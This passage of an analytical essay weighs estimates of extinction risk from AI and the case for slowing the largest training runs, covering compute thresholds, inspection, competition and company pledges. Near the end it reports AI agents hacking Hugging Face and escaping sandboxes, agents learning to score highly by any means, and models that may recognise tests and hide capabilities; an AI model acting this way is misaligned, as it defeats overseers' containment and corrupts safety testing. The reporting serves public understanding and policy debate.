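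Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, objects to using a single best guess for each step. He argues that intuitions tend to mislead people when the numbers are this uncertain, and that low-risk worlds are more likely than people had thought. Suppose each of the three steps has a chance of either 0.9 or 0.3, and a person has no idea which. The average for each step is 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 22 per cent. But in four of the eight possible combinations, the risk is about 8 per cent or lower. The average is 22 per cent mostly because of a few very dangerous combinations, one of which has a risk of 73 per cent. Bates's own best estimate of the risk from AI is about 1.6 per cent.

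He is right that the average hides this, and that someone can hold a high estimate and still think the world is probably fairly safe. But the average may still be the right number to act on, because if people can't tell whether they are in a safe world or a dangerous one, their chance of dying is 22 per cent.

### Takeover in September, extinction in October

In October, Turner gave the same odds for AI killing humanity within ten years as he had given in September for an AI takeover. EconoTimes could find no time period for the September estimate in the passage. If both numbers are exact and AI could kill everyone only by taking over, then any takeover would have to happen before October 2036 and leave no survivors.

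Other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to design a pandemic, could make up the difference, but they would have to be very dangerous. If 60 per cent of the takeovers Turner feared in September would kill everyone by 2036, they account for 20 of his 33 percentage points. The other 13 would have to come from the two thirds of futures without a takeover, so AI would have to wipe out humanity in one in five of those. This is hard to believe, given how difficult RAND's researchers found it would be to kill everyone. Turner's remark that nobody would have to tell an AI to do it also suggests he wasn't thinking of deliberate misuse.

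The invented calculation reaches a third for extinction only because it puts the probability of takeover at 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6), well above the estimate Turner gave in September.

Rounding could explain some of this. A speaker might say "roughly one in three" for a 40 per cent chance of takeover and "one in three" for a 28 per cent chance of extinction. Then 70 per cent of takeovers would have to kill everyone in time, which is still a lot but no longer absurd.

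Paul Christiano separated these outcomes more carefully in 2023. Techopedia reports that he gave a 46 per cent probability that humanity would "irreversibly mess up our future" within a decade of building powerful AI. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent, the chance of most people dying because of one at 11 per cent, and the chance of most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, at 9 per cent. If Turner also thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people, his September figure would imply a roughly 17 per cent chance of most people dying in a takeover and a smaller chance of everyone dying in one.

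The simplest explanation, which only Turner could confirm, is that he used his takeover estimate in New Delhi and described that outcome as the death of humanity. If so, his considered estimate for extinction within ten years is probably well below a third.

### How a number changes in the retelling

Other estimates besides Turner's have been restated as the chance of a different outcome. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. UnHerd reports the accompanying claim that the people who run AI companies see a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei gave the same range in October 2023, but according to ControlAI's collection of quotations, *AI Industry Leaders*, he was describing the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human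 civilization". In September 2025 he said there was a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Either wording would cover a permanent AI-run dictatorship, even if nobody died. Fortune also changed the outcome when it described the second remark as being about "our existence".

Christiano's figures can also cause confusion, because either could be quoted as his estimate. Fortune reported at the time that, in a single podcast interview, he gave perhaps a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. Researchers often call such estimates "p(doom)". According to PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, the term started as an inside joke, and different people use it for different outcomes.

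Comparisons can also overlook the period each estimate covers. Fortune reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. At a constant yearly risk, that is about 3.5 to 7 per cent per decade, so Turner's ten-year estimate is at least four times as high as Hinton's, rather than twice as high. Extending Turner's estimate to thirty years in the same way would give 70 per cent. Evan Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" is easier to compare with Turner's figure because Axios reports both for the same outcome and period.

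Some widely quoted figures don't measure probability. Fortune (2023) reported that almost half of the chief executives surveyed at the 2023 Yale CEO Summit said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. That figure is a share of executives, so it doesn't mean the risk is almost 50 per cent. A person could agree with the statement and still put the chance at one in a thousand.

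### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a think tank in Berkeley, avoided that mistake in the best-known survey by asking for a probability. In 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work on AI. IT Brew (2024) reported that they gave an "average" estimate of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction. PrivacyTools gives a mean of about 14 per cent.

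Both numbers are correct, because the 5 per cent is a median. Half of the researchers gave that answer or a lower one, and half gave that answer or a higher one. The mean adds up all the answers and divides by the number of people. Ten invented answers show how far apart the two can be:

$$0,\;1,\;1,\;2,\;5,\;5,\;10,\;20,\;30,\;70$$

The median of these is 5 and the mean is 14.4. The answer of 70 makes up almost half of the total. If that person had said 100, the mean would have risen to 17.4 and the median would have stayed at 5. No answer can be low enough to offset a very high one, because the scale stops at zero.

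The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean makes more sense for someone who has to act on one probability and thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less influence to a single high answer, but one answer of zero makes the whole group's estimate zero.

AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the version of the question with a mean answer of 14 per cent covered the next 100 years. Turner's estimate is more than six times the median answer, even though it covers a narrower outcome and a period one-tenth as long.

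The answers also suggest that many researchers had not thought hard about the question. AI Impacts gave different people different versions of it. The median was 5 per cent when the question covered any way AI could cause the outcome, but 10 per cent when it covered only humans being unable to control advanced AI. The narrower possibility can't be more likely, because the broader one includes it. The researchers probably gave it a higher number because the question made them think of a specific danger. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and machine learning researchers aren't necessarily experts on how civilizations end.

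Later surveys and panels have not cleared this up. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander relies on, just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment. The share in the AI Impacts survey was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, so opinion seems to have changed little in a year. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), The Conversation asked five academics for a verdict, and they disagreed. They weren't asked for probabilities, and five people would be too few in any case. The warnings of autumn 2026 are more recent, but they come from people who chose to speak up. Repeating the AI Impacts questions now, with a ten-year version that asks about extinction alone, would be much more informative.

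### The forecasting tournament

Surveys take people's first answers, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change one another's minds. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts' was 3 per cent. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* led with this difference in optimism. Months of argument did little to close the gap, so more debate may not produce an agreed number.

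Turner's estimate is almost 90 times the superforecasters' figure and 11 times the experts', for a period that ends 64 years earlier. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts put this at 12 per cent, four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters at about 2 per cent, between five and six times as likely. Turner can't hold a similar ratio, because four times one in three is more than 100 per cent. He has to think that if AI kills a tenth of the population, it will usually go on to kill everyone.

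The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and the participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would progress. That is a good reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, but it can't explain most of the gap between them and Turner. Suppose the superforecasters had put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at only 10 per cent, and it should have been 100 per cent. If they changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise tenfold, to 3.8 per cent. The rest of the disagreement must be about whether AI would take over and whether everyone would then die, and benchmark results can't settle those questions.

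In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found no clear link between participants' accuracy on them and the extinction risk they had forecast. So the tournament doesn't show that good forecasters should worry less, only that people with excellent records on other questions can study this one for months and still give estimates far from one in three.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

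Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In 2024 they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people were using "pseudo-quantification" to make speculation look rigorous. In their view, a government that restricts what companies and citizens may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a number from someone's intuition isn't one.

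An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting how many similar drivers had one last year, but there is no set of similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Someone might compare it to the species that humans have wiped out, or to past technologies that people wrongly feared, and the choice of comparison would largely determine the estimate.

A risk can also be calculated from a theory. Physicists did this before the first nuclear test in 1945. As The Economist recounts, Hans Bethe calculated that the explosion almost certainly couldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody has equations like that for what a superintelligence would do. Turner's theorems on power-seeking came closest in form, but they don't give the probability of a disaster.

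That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can show they are good at judging very rare events. The usual scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points and one who gave it 0.01 per cent loses almost none, so their scores barely differ even though the first forecast may be a hundred times too high.

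This is a strong objection to choosing between the tournament's estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent. It is weaker against an estimate as high as Turner's, because a person who said "one in three" about events that never happened would lose 0.11 points each time and soon have a visibly poor record. But Turner hasn't made a long series of such forecasts for anyone to score.

Irving does not claim that his 50 per cent estimate is precise, but he still treats it as a reason to act. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind answered "not zero", which is the hardest answer to fault but the least useful, because it would be true whether the risk were one in a million or nine in ten.

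Replacing the numbers with words would make the estimate harder to interpret. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. With Turner's number, people can at least see that they disagree with him, and by how much.

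The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid having a probability, because their decisions imply one. Suppose a measure costs $C$, extinction would be a loss of $H$, and the measure would remove a fraction $r$ of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

$$p^*=\frac{C}{r\,H}$$

If a measure removed a quarter of the risk and did 1 per cent as much harm as extinction, it would be worth adopting if the risk were above 4 per cent. A government that accepted those figures and still rejected the measure would be acting as if the risk were below 4 per cent, even if nobody in it had ever stated an estimate.

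This also shows why the estimate often doesn't need to be precise. If the threshold for adopting a measure is 4 per cent, Turner's 33, Hubinger's 10 and the AI Impacts median of 5 would all justify it, provided they refer to the same outcome and period. The superforecasters' 0.38 would not justify it. For a measure that costs a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.4 per cent, just above the superforecasters' estimate.

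Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that $C$ and $r$ are also guesses, and that $H$ is a worse one. If a government counts everyone who might ever be born, the loss becomes so large that the threshold is practically zero, and any measure that might help looks worthwhile however small the risk. The probability then no longer matters, and the same reasoning could justify heavy spending against alien invasion. A government that wants to use these numbers should therefore decide how much weight to give future generations before it looks at anybody's estimate.

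Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also creates a problem for their own side. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI would do more harm than good. They have made the second claim themselves, and it depends on a judgement about probabilities as much as Turner's does. Their case is stronger when they recommend measures that would be worth having whether the risk is 0.1 per cent or 30 per cent. Most precautions that also protect against ordinary hacking and accidents easily meet that standard. A government imposing an expensive restriction that makes sense only if Turner is roughly right would owe the public a better reason than his intuition.

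## Would slowing the largest training runs reduce the risk?

Turner wants the leading AI companies to slow their largest training runs, which would give safety researchers more time. Smaller laboratories and ordinary businesses would keep developing AI. According to EconoTimes, NDTV gave an Indian start-up's farming assistant as an example of what could continue.

The farming assistant is an easy case because it needs so little computation. A start-up that further trains an existing model with 10 billion parameters on a billion fragments of text performs about $6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. One of the largest training runs takes millions of times as many. It is much harder to say how large a run must be to count among the largest, or how much the companies should slow down. Turner doesn't seem to have given a figure for either.

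### How a rule could work

A regulator could define the largest runs by the total number of operations they use. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The total is

$$100{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times(7.8\times10^{6})\approx3.1\times10^{26}$$

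The regulator could check this figure against the model's size and the amount of text used to train it, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters trained on 35 trillion fragments would need about $3.2\times10^{26}$ operations. A company that wanted to understate the size of its run would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

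Several laws already use thresholds of this kind:

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish safety practices and report critical incidents, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
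| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Publish safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours |
| President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked | $10^{26}$ | Report training runs and safety test results to the government |

The hypothetical run exceeds all four thresholds, but none of these laws would make the company train more slowly. Turner's proposal would need another rule, such as a cap on run size that rises slightly each year, or a minimum time between model generations.

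Companies would have to register large training runs in advance, and inspectors would have to check that they weren't hiding others. These checks are feasible because large runs need so many chips. Training on 100,000 chips takes roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use, which is hard to conceal. A company that tried to hide the same run by using only 10,000 chips would need about two and a half years to finish it.

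Inspectors could also check that a registered run matched the company's description. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors would pick some intervals at random and repeat the computation. If the company had falsified a tenth of the intervals, inspectors who checked 30 would miss every falsified one only about 4 per cent of the time.

A company could evade these checks by spreading a run across many smaller data centres, or by claiming that chips were serving customers when they were training a model. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

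A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought AGI laboratories should pause if the capabilities were dangerous enough. Such a rule would target the danger more directly. But a model may recognize a test and hide what it can do, which isn't a problem for a rule based on how many chips the developer used.

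### What the extra time could buy

Models' capabilities are growing faster than companies' ability to check them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At a slower pace, researchers could finish studying one model's failures before their company trained its successor. They could also do more of this work while models are capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying but not to cause a catastrophe.

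A slowdown could also give people outside the companies time to prepare. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hardening could include fixing software flaws before AI systems that can find them become widely available.

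Another argument for slowing down should appeal to people who want AI to advance quickly. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill warns that a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. A modest slowdown now might harm the industry less than the backlash and regulation would.

How much a slowdown would reduce the risk depends on how hard alignment is. If developers can manage the danger while they build, as Amodei argued in January, extra time helps only a little. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's methods can't produce a safe superintelligence, a few extra months won't help much either. A slowdown is most valuable if researchers can solve the problem, but not by 2028. That seems quite likely, since researchers have made real progress on understanding and monitoring models but aren't close to being able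 to show that a superintelligence is safe.

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A rule that covered only the largest training runs would almost certainly not achieve that.

### Better methods and smaller runs

A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stayed just below $10^{26}$ operations could match the model from the $3.1\times10^{26}$ run about 13 months later. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the limit would gradually extend to the smaller laboratories that Turner wants to leave alone.

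Better methods also help the leading companies get around a cap. Suppose that without a rule they would make their largest runs four times bigger every year, while better methods made each operation three times as useful. The two together would multiply the effective size of a run by 12 each year. If a rule let the runs only double, the effective size would still grow sixfold. Progress that would have taken three years would then take

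$$3\times\frac{\ln 12}{\ln 6}\approx4.2\text{ years}$$

The rule would give about 14 months of extra time. It would give three years if methods did not improve, but only about six months if AI made them improve twice as fast, so that each operation became nine times as useful every year. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic therefore weakens the case for this particular rule, although it strengthens the case for having more time.

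One reply is that finding better methods also takes computing power. Researchers test methods in experiments that use the same scarce chips, and some improvements only show their value in a large run. But if companies couldn't use their chips for large runs, they might run more experiments and find better methods sooner. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit total research computation. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses, halving the computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 30 per cent. This broader limit would be more effective than a cap on single runs, but also more intrusive and harder to check.

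Much recent progress has also come after the main training run, from reinforcement learning and letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. A rule that limited only the main run would not cover these gains.

Slowing the largest training runs could also fail to address the source of the 2026 incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as part of the problem. An agent that learns to get a high score by any available means can become more dangerous without another giant training run.

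Regulators can partly fix this by counting every stage of training. California's law already includes later reinforcement learning in its total. Counting the computation a finished model uses to answer questions would be much less practical, because a popular but harmless chatbot could use more than a small group of dangerous agents.

### Rivals who don't slow down

The most common objection is that someone else will keep going. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, acknowledges "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic had already given way to that pressure in February, when, according to Dawn, it withdrew a pledge and said it would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it.

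Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. If that is right, only penalties would stop a company from breaking an agreement to slow down.

But a company whose leaders really believe that racing could kill them might race if others did, yet prefer to slow down if everybody did. Such a company would slow down without the threat of penalties if it had good evidence that its rivals had slowed too. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes the passage.

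Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that Anthropic meant it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, he said that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did publicly agree in September, which counts slightly against the prediction. But agreeing in public is easy, and verification would be useful because nobody would have to guess who was sincere.

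China is a harder problem. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. Amodei similarly argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped.

This objection is strong against a long halt by American companies alone, but weaker against a modest slowdown, because those companies have a lead. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and continue at full speed, while American ones slow to half speed. The Chinese companies would catch up after a year, in which the American companies would have made six months' progress. The American companies would therefore have gained six extra months for safety work without falling behind. The real lead may be shorter, and Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download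 and run, are catching up.

Bessent also assumes that the country that builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If Turner's fears are justified, a Chinese superintelligence would be as dangerous to China's leaders as an American one. They would have good reason to want a limit, but would still need a way to tell whether the United States was keeping to it.

Anthropic accepts that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex process of AI arms control. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Unlike warheads, chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were used for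 as well as where they were.

### Whether companies would use the time well

A company that has to delay its next big run might move its best people to safety research, or it might have them prepare an even bigger run for when the rule ends. If a company's stock of chips grew fourfold every year during a two-year freeze, its first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as its last one before. Such a sudden jump would make lessons from earlier models less useful. This is a good reason to slow the growth of training runs steadily instead of stopping them and letting them restart all at once.

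The pauses of summer 2026 give some evidence about how companies use extra time. Nolan reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause a model automatically if the teams couldn't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

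These improvements are useful, but they are mostly about containing models and do little to show what a model's aims are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of improvised decisions after an accident.

Lawmakers could allow faster AI development only once companies had met a safety standard. In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree on a common framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted companies to keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Such a condition would give companies a reason to use the slowdown for safety work, because they could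 speed up again once they had met it. Someone would still have to decide what counted as a demonstration, and nobody has a reliable test for the aims of a highly capable model.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

A slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor. Altman describes a similar danger in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026), where he calls for a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate.

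Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, as Fortune (2026) reports. Turner's proposal would do the same, because laboratories below the threshold could keep growing while those above it slowed. But the smaller laboratories could catch up only as far as the threshold, and if every company above it had to slow equally, the leaders would stay in the same order.

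A slowdown might even make the leading companies more money. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in June that a company recoups much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay to a release is expensive (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the same logic, a slowdown that covered every competitor would let each company sell its current model for longer before anyone overtook it.

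Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

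Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. A law requiring each company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with one another. Turner's failed attempt to change Google's Pentagon contract also gives him a personal reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary pledges.

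### What the companies have promised

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. That was less than many headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

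Amodei went further on 12 September, publishing an essay that called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani. Hindustan Times quotes Altman endorsing the "need to pace the frontier". He later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. By then OpenAI had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

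This was a real change for OpenAI. In June it had argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But neither Huamani nor Stan mentions a maximum size for training runs, a starting date or a penalty for breaking the agreement. The companies seem to have agreed that they should slow down, though apparently without saying what each would do.

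Pachocki's statement commits OpenAI to even less, because he was judging what is responsible, not announcing company policy. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* briefly mentions Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. Such a body could be a sensible place to set thresholds and inspection rules, but the proposal doesn't bind Google or anyone else.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores advises people to watch what companies lobby for. According to Axios, he complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wanted verifiable limits on the pace of AI development would need audits of some kind, so whether it supports them is a better test of its intentions than an essay or a post.

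### What governments have done

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He asked why industry leaders would want rules that he thought could bankrupt them. The economic stakes help explain his attitude. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

His administration has nevertheless delayed AI companies more forcefully than the companies have delayed themselves. Nolan reports that over the summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Delaying a release can reduce misuse, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

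On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

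Neither deadline requires a company to train more slowly. The auditors could still help with a slowdown if they get access to records of training runs and chip use, because a government can't enforce a limit that nobody can check. If they only confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, they will make little difference to Turner's proposal.

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, which goes much further than Turner does. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. A ban would also need a way to identify superintelligence before anyone had built it, which is harder than counting the operations in a training run. Still, a British law could matter more than the country's share of the world's data centres suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in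 London.

### Whether any company has slowed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Nolan called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, so Google had apparently not announced one by early September. Later in September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a sandbox again and that it was pausing training a second time, according to a headline on Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

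These pauses were probably expensive, and they show that some delay is possible despite commercial pressure. But they covered only some training, and each followed an incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within weeks of its first pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. No leading company has publicly committed to slowing the growth of its largest training runs, which is what Turner asked for.
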